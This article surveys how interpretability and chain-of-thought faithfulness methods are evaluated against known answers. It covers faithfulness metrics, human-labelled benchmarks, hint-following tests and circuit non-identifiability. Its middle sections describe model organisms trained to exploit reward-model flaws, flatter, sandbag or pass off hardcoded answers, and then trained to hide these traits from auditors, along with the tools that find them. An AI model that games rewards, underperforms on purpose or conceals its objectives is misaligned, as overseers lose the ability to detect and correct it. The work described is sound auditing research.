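- **Counterfactual Edits** inserts a word into the question. The explanation fails if the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the word.
- **Simulatability** checks whether the explanation helps a second, smaller model predict the answer.
- **Early Answering** keeps only the first third of the explanation.
- **Adding Mistakes** changes a word so that the explanation no longer makes sense.
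- **Filler Tokens** replaces the explanation with dots.
- **Paraphrasing** rewords the explanation, which should leave the answer alone.
- **CC-SHAP** compares the input words' contributions to the answer and to the explanation.

For Early Answering, Adding Mistakes and Filler Tokens, the score is the drop in the probability of the model's answer when the damaged explanation replaces the original. The larger the drop, the more faithful the explanation counts as being. For Paraphrasing, the score is 1 minus the drop.

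The published version leaves out Counterfactual Edits because that metric requires the model to write a new explanation for each altered question, so the prepared pair of explanations would no longer apply.

There are four tasks:

- **FactCheck** asks yes-or-no questions like the one about Paris.
- **Analogy** asks, for example, "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to" what. One copy can use the fact that both cities are capitals. The other has a different capital for one of the countries, so it can only use the fact that both are cities there.
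- **Object Counting** asks how many items in a list are, say, fruits. The edits change which items count but not the total.
- **Multi-hop** asks questions that need several facts, such as whether Baldwin has more children than Eastwood. Eastwood has seven, and the edits give Baldwin three or four.

Zaman and Srivastava wrote or generated most of the explanations to match the edits, because a model's own explanation may not mention the edited fact. They used two small models from 2024, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each cell below gives the diagnosticity for Gemma, then for Qwen.

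| Metric | FactCheck | Analogy | Object Counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | 0.507 / 0.501 | 0.501 / 0.501 | 0.500 / 0.499 | 0.512 / 0.502 |
| CC-SHAP, post-hoc | 0.540 / 0.554 | 0.898 / 0.345 | 0.466 / 0.551 | 0.658 / 0.438 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.598 / 0.559 | 0.939 / 0.318 | 0.506 / 0.539 | 0.488 / 0.442 |
| Early Answering | 0.838 / 0.756 | 0.859 / 0.534 | 0.724 / 0.566 | 0.435 / 0.468 |
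| Adding Mistakes | 0.427 / 0.534 | 0.639 / 0.590 | 0.579 / 0.614 | 0.402 / 0.542 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.525 / 0.556 | 0.430 / 0.535 | 0.385 / 0.425 | 0.525 / 0.448 |
| Filler Tokens | 0.893 / 0.828 | 0.810 / 0.561 | 0.843 / 0.630 | 0.585 / 0.682 |

Filler Tokens was the only metric to beat chance significantly on every task with both models. Of the other 48 scores, 16 were 0.5 or lower.

### What Filler Tokens responds to

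The success of Filler Tokens is less impressive than it seems, because the metric gives the higher score to whichever explanation makes the model more confident in its answer. Replacing both explanations with dots makes the two damaged inputs nearly the same, so the model gives its answer nearly the same probability in each case. Subtracting that probability from both scores doesn't change their order.

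Zaman and Srivastava's variations on the metric support this. The original metric replaces each character with three dots, so a longer explanation leaves more dots. When they instead replaced every explanation with a single group of three symbols, FactCheck diagnosticity for Qwen rose to 0.948, whether the symbols were dots, stars, dashes, dollar signs or paragraph marks. This is the expected result if the damaged input cancels out.

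Outside this test, a model's confidence in its answer is a poor guide to whether its explanation is faithful. A persuasive explanation could make the model more confident even if it had reached the answer another way.

The ranking of the metrics also depends on how the drop is calculated. In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, Zaman and Srivastava ignored the sign of the change in probability. They concluded that all the metrics often failed to beat chance and that Paraphrasing was the most reliable. On FactCheck with Gemma, Filler Tokens scored 0.280 in that version and 0.893 in the final one.

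For example, suppose the answer has a probability of 0.99 with the true explanation, 0.60 with the false one and 0.95 when dots replace the explanation. Compared with the dots, the true explanation changes the probability by 0.04 and the false one by −0.35, so the true explanation scores higher. If the sign is ignored, the false one scores higher. Zaman and Srivastava reasonably argue that an explanation shouldn't get credit when the model becomes more confident without it. Still, keeping the sign probably accounts for most of the change from one of the worst scores to the best.

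The first version also counted ties as failures, which made yes-or-no metrics look far worse than chance. A yes-or-no form of Filler Tokens, which checks only whether the answer changes, scored 0.008 on FactCheck with Qwen in the first version and 0.500 in the final one. Together, these scores imply that the metric gave both explanations the same result in about 98% of pairs, so its low first score came from ties rather than from choosing false explanations.

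Continuous scores can separate such pairs. In the final version, they beat their yes-or-no counterparts in 12 of 16 comparisons using Qwen, though Paraphrasing did worse on three of the four tasks.

Damaging text can also have side effects. In one example, the prompt states that the baseball player Satchel Paige plays hurling, and the question is whether he plays baseball. When Early Answering cut the explanation off at "Satchel Paige profess", the probability of "No" fell from 0.96 to 0.05, although the prompt still contained the edited fact. The answer may have depended on the missing words, or the broken sentence may itself have changed the answer. When Zaman and Srivastava shortened explanations at more natural points, the gap between the two models narrowed on three tasks and widened on Analogy.

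### Did the edits work?

The main experiments edit a model by adding a sentence such as "New Fact: Rihanna is a researcher" to the prompt, without changing the weights. An explanation that calls Rihanna a lawyer then contradicts the prompt, and a metric can succeed by detecting that contradiction. The test is therefore partly another test of consistency, this time between the explanation and the prompt.

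To check the edits, Zaman and Srivastava measured how predictable each explanation was, using the probabilities the edited model gave to its words. The explanation that matched the edit should be more predictable. It was in nearly every FactCheck pair, but in fewer than half of the Analogy pairs, perhaps because the models had learned the capitals too well before the edits. Zaman and Srivastava call the Analogy results unreliable, including CC-SHAP's two best scores.

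This check shows that the edit affected the probabilities the model assigns to text, but not that the model used the edited fact to reach its answer, since words that repeat the prompt get higher probability whether or not the model reasons from them.

Answers on FactCheck are better evidence that the model used the edited fact. An unedited model should say that Paris is the capital of France, so a "No" suggests that the edit changed the answer. In the other three tasks, the correct answer is the same with or without the edit. A model could ignore the new fact about Baldwin and still answer correctly from what it already knew, in which case the supposedly true explanation would be false.

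One of the paper's examples shows another way the known answer can fail. The edited facts are that P. G. Wodehouse died in 1978 and *The Hunger Games* came out in 2008, and the question is whether the book was his favorite. According to the explanation, it couldn't have been, but the model's preferred answer was "yes", with a probability of 0.59, so the explanation can't be the reason for that answer.

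Zaman and Srivastava also tried MEMIT, a method that writes new facts into a model's weights, and repeated the test with explanations that the model itself wrote. The table shows the results for Filler Tokens in these and other settings, all with Qwen models. Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to follow requests.

| Setting | FactCheck | Analogy | Object Counting | Multi-hop |
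|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.828 | 0.561 | 0.630 | 0.682 |
| Facts written into the weights | 0.498 | 0.768 | 0.496 | not tested |
| Explanations written by the model | 0.485 | 0.495 | 0.528 | 0.507 |
| Instruction-tuned model, same size | 0.578 | 0.934 | 0.663 | 0.640 |
| Instruction-tuned model, 72 billion weights | 0.538 | 0.218 | 0.903 | 0.678 |

The 0.498 for FactCheck is weak evidence about the metric, because MEMIT's edits often failed on that task. On Object Counting, MEMIT's edits passed the check more often than the prompt edits did, but Filler Tokens still fell to chance. This is what one would expect if the metric had been detecting contradictions with the prompt, though results from one task and one model can't establish that it was.

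Explanations written by the model are closest to ordinary use. When the methods were tested on them, Filler Tokens scored near chance on every task, and Paraphrasing did best, with scores from 0.510 to 0.670. But on Analogy and Object Counting, the model's explanations often failed to mention the edited fact, so the test no longer had a clearly true and a clearly false explanation to compare. Averaged over the tasks, the differences from the main experiment were not statistically significant.

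Even where the edits work, the false explanations all state something the edited model should reject. The nursing explanation may have been right that the applicant had more experience, but it was misleading because it left out her sex. A metric that detects the wrong capital of France may miss an omission like that.

### Labels from people

Experts can also provide the answers. For *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), two specialists in language-model reasoning worked over several rounds to label chains of thought from four models as faithful or unfaithful. For each unfaithful chain, they also recorded the main reason and, where possible, the steps at fault.

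*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) used these labels to test several ways of detecting unfaithful reasoning. One, a step-removal metric, deletes each reasoning step in turn and averages the absolute change in the probability of the final answer. Like Filler Tokens, it treats a larger change as a sign of faithfulness. Another used the language model GPT-4o-mini as a judge, giving it the question and the reasoning but not the correct answer.

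The table gives AUROC, which here is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen unfaithful chain of thought as less faithful than a randomly chosen faithful one. It covers the 633 chains of thought with every measurement available.

| Method | All | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step removal | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Calling every wrong answer unfaithful | 0.696 | – | – |
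| Language-model judge | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |

Step removal was worse than chance, and it did worst where the model's answer was correct. Among the correct answers, the average score was 0.230 for chains of thought labelled faithful and 0.405 for those labelled unfaithful. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, so the answer's probability hardly changes. Reasoning invented to support a predetermined answer may hold up less well when a step is removed.

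Filler Tokens relies on a similar idea, yet it did best in Zaman and Srivastava's test. The two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Zaman and Srivastava compare two explanations of the same answer, so how easily the model could answer without an explanation affects both scores equally. When the explanations come from different questions, that ease varies and can outweigh everything else that affects the scores. Someone deciding which chains of thought to trust in a large collection has to compare across questions.

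The judge did much better, scoring 0.782 on all 1,303 fully labelled chains of thought. But the judge and the human experts both work from the text, so they can agree about reasoning that looks suspicious and still both miss a false explanation that looks sound.

The main weakness of a human label is that the expert has to infer what the model computed from its chain of thought, which is the same text the metric is supposed to assess. When a researcher plants a fact or sets a network's weights, the correct answer comes from what the researcher did.

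In the benchmark, the experts marked 45% of the chains of thought with wrong answers as unfaithful, but only 14% of those with correct answers. Angdembay and colleagues think it plausible that the experts knew which answers were correct. If so, some labels may reflect whether the answer was correct instead of whether the chain of thought was faithful, even though a chain of thought can faithfully describe mistaken reasoning.

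The labels have also changed. Wrong answers made up 69% of the unfaithful cases in the release that Angdembay and colleagues analysed, compared with about 52% based on the counts in the benchmark's paper. Until July 2026 the documentation also mixed up the codes for correct and wrong answers, so a researcher who relied on it would have swapped the two groups. That error did not affect the labels themselves.

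### Answers that a hint produced

Angdembay and colleagues built another test that doesn't rely on human labels. They asked a model a question, and if it answered incorrectly, they asked again and added "I think the answer is" followed by the correct answer. They kept the cases where the model switched to the suggested answer without mentioning the suggestion. For comparison, they used questions the model had answered correctly without help.

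Llama-3.1-8B produced 185 such hinted chains of thought and Qwen-2.5-7B produced 70. Step removal could be computed on the algebra questions, where its AUROC was 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen, again below chance.

The test makes that result more likely, as Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge. The model can solve the comparison questions unaided, so removing a step should matter less for them whether or not the reasoning is faithful.

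The labels are also uncertain because the model's answers vary between attempts. On another attempt without the hint, Llama solved 59% of the problems it had first got wrong, so it may have solved some of the hinted problems properly the second time. Also, an explanation that doesn't mention the hint isn't necessarily false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2026) makes this point about hint-based tests in general. A hint might lead a model to try a different method, which it then carries out and reports accurately.

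*Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, May 2026) also compares metrics with constructed known answers. According to Angdembay and colleagues, it reports AUROCs below chance for metrics that alter the explanation or the input.

Constructed cases may not resemble the unfaithful reasoning that models produce unprompted. Angdembay and colleagues trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity to recognise two kinds of constructed case. In one, the researchers told the model the correct answer and instructed it to write a convincing justification. In the other, the model had followed a hint. They then tested the classifiers on the human-labelled chains of thought.

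The classifiers recognised instructed justifications in all seven models tested, but they did no better than chance on the human-labelled cases. For Llama, the classifier trained on hinted cases transferred to wrong answers, with an average AUROC of 0.616, but for Qwen, the classifier trained on hinted mathematics problems did not. The instructed cases may differ from natural unfaithfulness, or the human labels may reflect something else, and this comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

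## Language models trained to have a hidden behaviour

Zaman and Srivastava planted single facts and compared explanations of single answers. Other researchers plant a lasting habit or goal in a full-size language model, train the model not to admit to it, and give the model to an investigator who doesn't know the trait. They call the result a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in place of people.

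The external metric is whether the investigator finds the trait. Nobody needs to know which components produce the trait, because the tester doesn't compare an attribution or a circuit with a correct one. If an explanation tool works, investigators who have it should find the trait more often than those who don't.

### A model with a secret objective

Marks and colleagues set up a contest of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the two stages of training:

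1. The training text included invented documents about a fake Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences in conversation and to conceal why.

A model with a general objective of pleasing reward models should also act on the other five preferences, whereas a model that learned each habit separately should not. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, also held back five preferences, and found that their model acted on those as well. This is good evidence that the training produced more than separate habits. It doesn't prove that the model has an objective, because the documents described all 52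 preferences, and a model that only imitated the AI systems in them could also act on the five that were held back.

Three of the four human teams in the original contest found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The interpretability audit used a sparse autoencoder whose training data included the invented documents. Marks and colleagues also had the model write text outside its usual role. The samples revealed something about the preferences 1.2% of the time when the model wrote the user's next message and 11.4% of the time when it described the assistant in the third person. Both techniques failed almost completely on the rebuilt model, so whether a technique works can depend on how a particular model learned to hide its objective.

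Human auditors can attempt the contest only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced them with a language-model agent that could chat with the audited model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent won 13% of the time, or 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many agents. These figures may be too high, because the researchers had used the same contest to develop the agent.

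Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability tools and training-data search were key to winning. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained without them. The autoencoder may have been an indirect way of searching for the documents.

### Turning internal activity into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted a tool that could find the objective without the documents. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. One turns the target model's activity at a single token into a short text, and the other reconstructs the activity from that text alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible.

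The researchers trained the tool on generic text and gave it to an auditing agent. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that agents with the tool found the underlying motivation in 12% to 15% of audits without access to the training data. Agents without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders trained on generic data revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea of reward-model bias that connected them.

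Most audits still failed, and the result depended on where the tool read the model's activity. The successful version read a layer just before the middle of the network. Versions trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network often mentioned particular habits but never mentioned reward models.

The network that writes the text also starts as a copy of the target, so its weights contain what the target learned from the invented documents. It may sometimes use that knowledge instead of the activity it receives. This matters to anyone who takes the text as an accurate description of the activity, but not to an auditor who only wants the answer.

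### Does better reconstruction make the text more accurate?

These autoencoders let researchers compare an internal metric, reconstruction, directly with known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested three Claude models on five tasks where they knew some of the information the activity should contain. Scores rose with explained variance, although some gains were small. On one task, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 83% to 86%.

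The rate of false claims about the input text, however, stayed roughly flat during training. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the tool named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that would separate true claims from false ones:

- **Effect on reconstruction:** deleting a true claim damaged reconstruction more than deleting a false one on average, but the difference was too noisy to settle individual cases.
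- **Repetition:** claims that recurred in the explanations of neighboring tokens were more likely to be true.

In the second result, explanations that agreed with each other were more likely to be correct. But these were claims about the input that a reader can check against the passage. The pattern may not hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

With longer training, an explanation tool can keep improving on an internal metric while getting worse on an external one. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, followed 12 training runs on Qwen3-8B. Every test score improved over the first 100 steps. Over the next 400, reconstruction kept improving, and for most of that time the tool also got better at revealing a secret word planted in the model. But it got worse at revealing when a book excerpt was written.

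Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information useful for reconstruction may displace information useful to an auditor. In the extreme case, the tool could repeat the input word for word, and the second network could rebuild the activity well from text that contained nothing about what the model did with the input.

This problem, called text inversion, also affects activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activity. In one example from *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the oracle reveals that a model is playing a guessing game and that its secret word is "tree". *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can do as well by reconstructing the nearby text and answering from it as by genuinely reading the activity.

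Secret-word models can rule out text inversion. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on three models that had different secret words but received identical text. The tool gave three different answers, and text inversion can't explain the difference.

### AuditBench

One hidden objective is a small sample. AuditBench has 56 models, made by planting 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways each. The behaviours include flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and passing off hardcoded answers as solutions to impossible programming problems. The four versions combine two choices:

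- **Planting:** the researchers trained the model either on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it.
- **Concealment:** they trained it either to imitate evasive answers or with KTO, a method that also penalises confessions.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that, before concealment training, models that learned their behaviour from documents admitted it on about 51% of test prompts, while models that learned it from conversations did so on about 9%. Concealment training with KTO reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

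The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under test, and in most tests it also had an extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. This rule doesn't penalise wrong guesses, so a tool that also suggests many traits the model doesn't have can still score well.

| Extra tool | Audits won |
|---|---|
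| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing from a chosen opening, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Changing internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools only collect more of the model's writing. Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity helped mainly on the easiest models. The next table compares, in percentage points, the average of five such tools with ordinary chat.

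| | Planted with documents | Planted with conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed by imitation | +6.7 | Less than 1 either way |
| Concealed with KTO | −3.5 | −3.8 |

Some individual results were much better. On one model trained to be skeptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. It succeeded in 15 with each of two tools that use a helper model.

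Sheshadri and colleagues also scored each tool without the agent. In one test, they asked a language model that knew the planted behaviour whether the tool's output pointed to it. Tools that scored well on such tests often did not help the agent win more often, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. A judge that knows the behaviour can recognise clues that are of little use to an agent that doesn't. For example, in the model that hardcodes answers, a sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents then asked general questions about coding and puzzles and missed the behaviour.

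The agent accounts for part of the gap. It never used the plain text-continuation tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. A stronger agent might make better use of the same evidence, so a low score doesn't show that a tool's explanations are wrong.

### Asking the model, and reading its internals

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of models to have known behaviours, then trained one small add-on that makes each model describe its own behaviour. On AuditBench, the agent succeeded in 59% of audits with the add-on, compared with 53% for the next-best tool they tested. The lead may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool.

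With the add-on, the rebuilt reward-model exploiter named 16 of its 52 preferences, up from 2 without it, but never mentioned the objective behind them. The reports also include false alarms. Two models trained to underperform on purpose described deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of their responses, but comparable models that don't underperform also described it in 15.8% of theirs.

When a model's answers can reveal the trait, an interpretability tool may seem useful only because it leads the investigator to ask better questions. *Pando* controls for this when it scores tools by how much they help an agent predict a model's decisions. Some of its 720 models give their true decision rule when asked for a reason, some give a false one, and the rest were not trained to give reasons.

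When models stated their true rules, asking them worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. When they gave false reasons or none, gradient-based attribution raised prediction accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which translates intermediate activity into likely next words, gave no reliable benefit. *Pando* attributes the difference to gradients tracking the fields that determined the decision, while most of the other tools' outputs mainly reflected which fields were present and what values they had.

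### Is the planted answer a fair test?

A planted trait is a known answer only if the model has it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all their models showed the planted behaviour more than the original Llama did, but this is a weak test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set a stricter test in advance. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary Qwen3-14B. Only 7 of the 13 AuditBench models it checked passed. If a model rarely shows its planted behaviour, an investigator may miss it because there was little to find.

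A trait can also be too easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after narrow training (training on a single subject). They ran both versions on 10,000 ordinary texts, subtracted one version's activity from the other's at the first five tokens, and averaged the differences. They translated this average into words, or added it to the model's activity as it wrote.

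The differences revealed the planted traits even though the texts had nothing to do with them. For a model trained to love cats, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the difference was added, a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist produced a line about "cozy cat coffee".

Minder and colleagues tested an agent on 33 such models:

| Agent | Found the general subject | Found most of the details |
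|---|---|---|
| With activity differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| With 50 questions only | 39% | 1% |

The broad training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant left few or no traces. A tool that relies on such traces to find a planted trait could therefore miss a trait learned in ordinary training.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time. When they removed the trace from three models, all three got worse at predicting their training data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

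### Making planted traits harder to read

To reduce these traces, Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated text into the training data. Adding one unrelated text for every ten on the subject weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, the agents could no longer reliably identify anything more specific than the general subject. But mixing also weakened the planted beliefs, especially in one small Llama model, so the agents' task may have become harder partly because the trait itself was weaker.

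Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, controlled for this by keeping the frequency with which models showed the trait nearly constant. They planted three harmless traits in small models: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. Under these conditions, mixing was not a reliable remedy. Across eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the trait harder to find in two, easier to find in two and made little difference in four.

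Two other remedies worked better. Mixing the trait into the varied data of the model's original training usually produced some of the hardest models to interpret. The other remedy was distillation, which here means training a clean model on the answers of a model that already has the trait. Activation oracles identified the trait 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% in the distilled ones. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that distillation removes the unnatural style of the data first used to teach the trait, because the new model is trained on examples of the trait only in ordinary answers.

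The ranking of training methods by how hard they made the trait to read changed with the trait, the base model and the tool, so a tool's score on models made in one way is a poor guide to its score on others. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made in many ways and reporting how often each model shows its trait. Their results come from models with about a billion weights. Models that are harder to read are also not necessarily more realistic, since a distilled trait may be hard to read for reasons that don't apply to a naturally acquired one.

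*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes checking that the model has the trait, that it keeps its general abilities, and that its reasoning and internal activity still look natural. The researchers planted demographic biases in models that reason about medical cases, and found that a training method based on merging models did better on the last two checks. Training on pairs of better and worse answers also kept models closer to the original than training on examples to imitate. But a model can pass all three checks and still represent its trait differently from a model that acquired it by accident.

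*Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise calls it unclear whether a tool's advantage on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe one case where it seems to. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Their tool's explanations suggested that the model had taken the users for native speakers of those languages. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. But they present this as a case study, and a collection of successful cases can't show how often the tool would have pointed to the wrong cause.

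## Small networks with several valid explanations

Every benchmark so far assumes that there is one correct explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough for a computer to search through the candidate explanations. They call an explanation identifiable, a term from statistics, if it is the only one that meets the criteria for being valid.

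### Two recipes for one truth table

XOR, or "exclusive or", takes two inputs, A and B, that are each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Two ways to compute it are "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

| A | B | A or B | Both | A without B | B without A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
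| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The recipes all give the same outputs, so a tester has to look at the steps in between to tell which one a network uses. A neuron that is active only when both inputs are 1 would suggest the "not both" recipe, while one that is active only when A is 1 and B is 0 would suggest a different one.

The network might not use that neuron, so the tester also has to intervene on it. Suppose a neuron seems to carry "both". The tester runs the network on (1, 1), where the output is 0, but sets this neuron to the activity it had on (1, 0). If the neuron does carry "both", the output should change to 1, because "A or B" is still 1 and "both" is now 0.

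Even this may not settle the question, because a network can contain working neurons for both recipes, or a neuron whose activity fits more than one description. For example, a neuron's activity might be 0 when neither A nor B is 1, 0.5 when only one of them is, and 1 when both are. If any activity above 0.3 counts as "on", the neuron computes "A or B", but with a cut-off of 0.8 it computes "A and B".

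The choice of variables causes a deeper problem. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates it with a four-input circuit that checks whether the first two inputs match, whether the last two match, and whether those two results match. The first result and the final answer together determine the second result, so someone could describe the same system without the second result. In that description, the system computes the final answer directly from all four inputs and then copies it to the output. The two descriptions are exact translations of each other. Geiger and colleagues suggest that generalisation and prediction offer the best way to approach questions about which description to prefer.

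### Searching for every explanation

Méloux and colleagues trained a small network to compute XOR. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They then applied two common strategies for explaining networks.

Starting from circuits, the researchers ran each possible one by itself, with the rest of the network removed, and kept those that gave the right answer on all the test data. For each neuron in these circuits, they looked for logic gates (simple operations such as "and" or "or") whose output matched whether the neuron's activity was above or below a cut-off. Each gate also had to fit the gates already assigned to the neurons feeding into that neuron. A full set of matching gates is one interpretation of the circuit.

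**Starting from algorithms**, they took a logical formula for XOR and looked for neurons that could carry its intermediate values. They tested candidates by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of input pairs for which a swap like the one for "both" above has the effect the formula predicts. XOR has four possible inputs, which make 16 pairs, and a perfect match passes on all of them.

| What they counted | Number that passed |
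|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Readings per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Readings in total | 45,543 |
| Perfect ways to place either of two candidate formulas in the network | 159 |

Both candidate formulas matched, each in several places. The criteria therefore failed to single out a circuit, a reading, an algorithm or a location.

### How much do the explanations differ?

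The totals overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By this definition, adding one idle connection to a circuit produces an explanation incompatible with the original.

The paper's appendix lists all 24 readings of one circuit from another XOR network with the same layout. These readings use only six sets of cut-offs. The four readings that share a set assign the same 0s and 1s to the neurons on every input, and differ only in what the gates would do with combinations that never occur. For example, one neuron receives "not both" and "neither". "Neither" can't be 1 while "not both" is 0, so only three combinations occur, and on those an "or" gate gives the same result as copying "not both".

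The other differences are more substantial. Half of the readings treat one neuron as "not both" and half treat it as "neither". Judging by the cut-offs, this neuron has three levels of activity, for zero, one and two active inputs, like the imagined neuron above. A count of active inputs would describe it better than either gate, but the experiment allowed only readings with two values.

The causal test was more selective. Of the 56 formulas for XOR that Méloux and colleagues listed, only four matched this network. All four use "A or B" and "both", or their opposites, and none uses "A without B". This supports the "not both" recipe for this network, but it doesn't show exactly which neurons carry out the recipe, because either of two neurons could carry "A or B".

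### The argument and the assumption it depends on

The case against relying on the criteria has three steps:

1. Several explanations of the same behaviour meet every criterion.
2. These explanations conflict, so at most one of them is correct.
3. Therefore some explanations that meet every criterion are incorrect, and meeting the criteria cannot show that an explanation is correct.

Someone could reject step 2 and say that several of the explanations are correct. For instance, a network might compute "A or B" in two different neurons. In that case, a benchmark with a single reference circuit can mark a valid answer wrong. If the reference circuit includes one of the neurons and a method finds the other, the method's precision and recall both fall.

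*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes this complaint about Tracr-based benchmarks and InterpBench. The complaint is weaker for these benchmarks than for circuits found in ordinary models, because compiled networks have few spare connections and InterpBench's training discourages components outside the reference circuit from influencing the answer.

### Would stricter criteria leave only one?

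Simplicity is an obvious extra criterion. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a real case in which two research teams gave conflicting explanations of how the same model performed the same task. They recommend choosing between such explanations partly by how simple they are, how hard they are to adjust after the fact, and how well they predict new observations. These criteria are sensible, but they may favor different explanations, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that even different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently.

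Requiring circuits to match the model's output more closely makes them more alike, though they can still differ widely. Chen and colleagues repeatedly searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete a sentence about Mary and John giving away an apple. When a circuit only had to favor the right name, the least similar pair shared 6.4% of their combined connections. When it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the least similar pair shared 34.0%.

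A causal test is also only as strict as its rules for matching a network's activity to an algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly general assumptions, a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any algorithm to any network that solves the same task. In their experiments, flexible mappings gave language models with random weights a perfect interchange score on the Mary and John task, even though those models can't do the task. Linear mappings came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model. Restricting the mapping therefore helps, but it requires an assumption about how the network stores information. Testing on new inputs also gives some protection, because the proof doesn't guarantee that a tester can learn the mapping from limited data.

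*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two causes of the problem. If the evidence is too weak to separate the candidate explanations, researchers can narrow the kinds of explanation they allow. If the network has several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour, researchers need more targeted interventions to learn how they interact. The paper also recommends running every method on randomised networks, as Sutter and colleagues did, to see whether it finds an explanation where there should be none.

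### Do other networks leave fewer options?

Méloux and colleagues used XOR and other logic gates to test whether their result depended on network size or training. A "placement" here is a way to match a formula perfectly to neurons.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Hidden layers widened from 2 to 5 neurons | Median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and of placements from 8 to 3,700 |
| Network trained on up to 6 gates at once | Both counts fell up to 4 gates, with no clear change after that |
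| Training continued to a lower error | Slightly fewer formulas matched at the lowest errors |
| Noise added to the training inputs | Average number of circuits fell from 52.3 to 28.6, but total readings rose from 107,000 to 285,000 |
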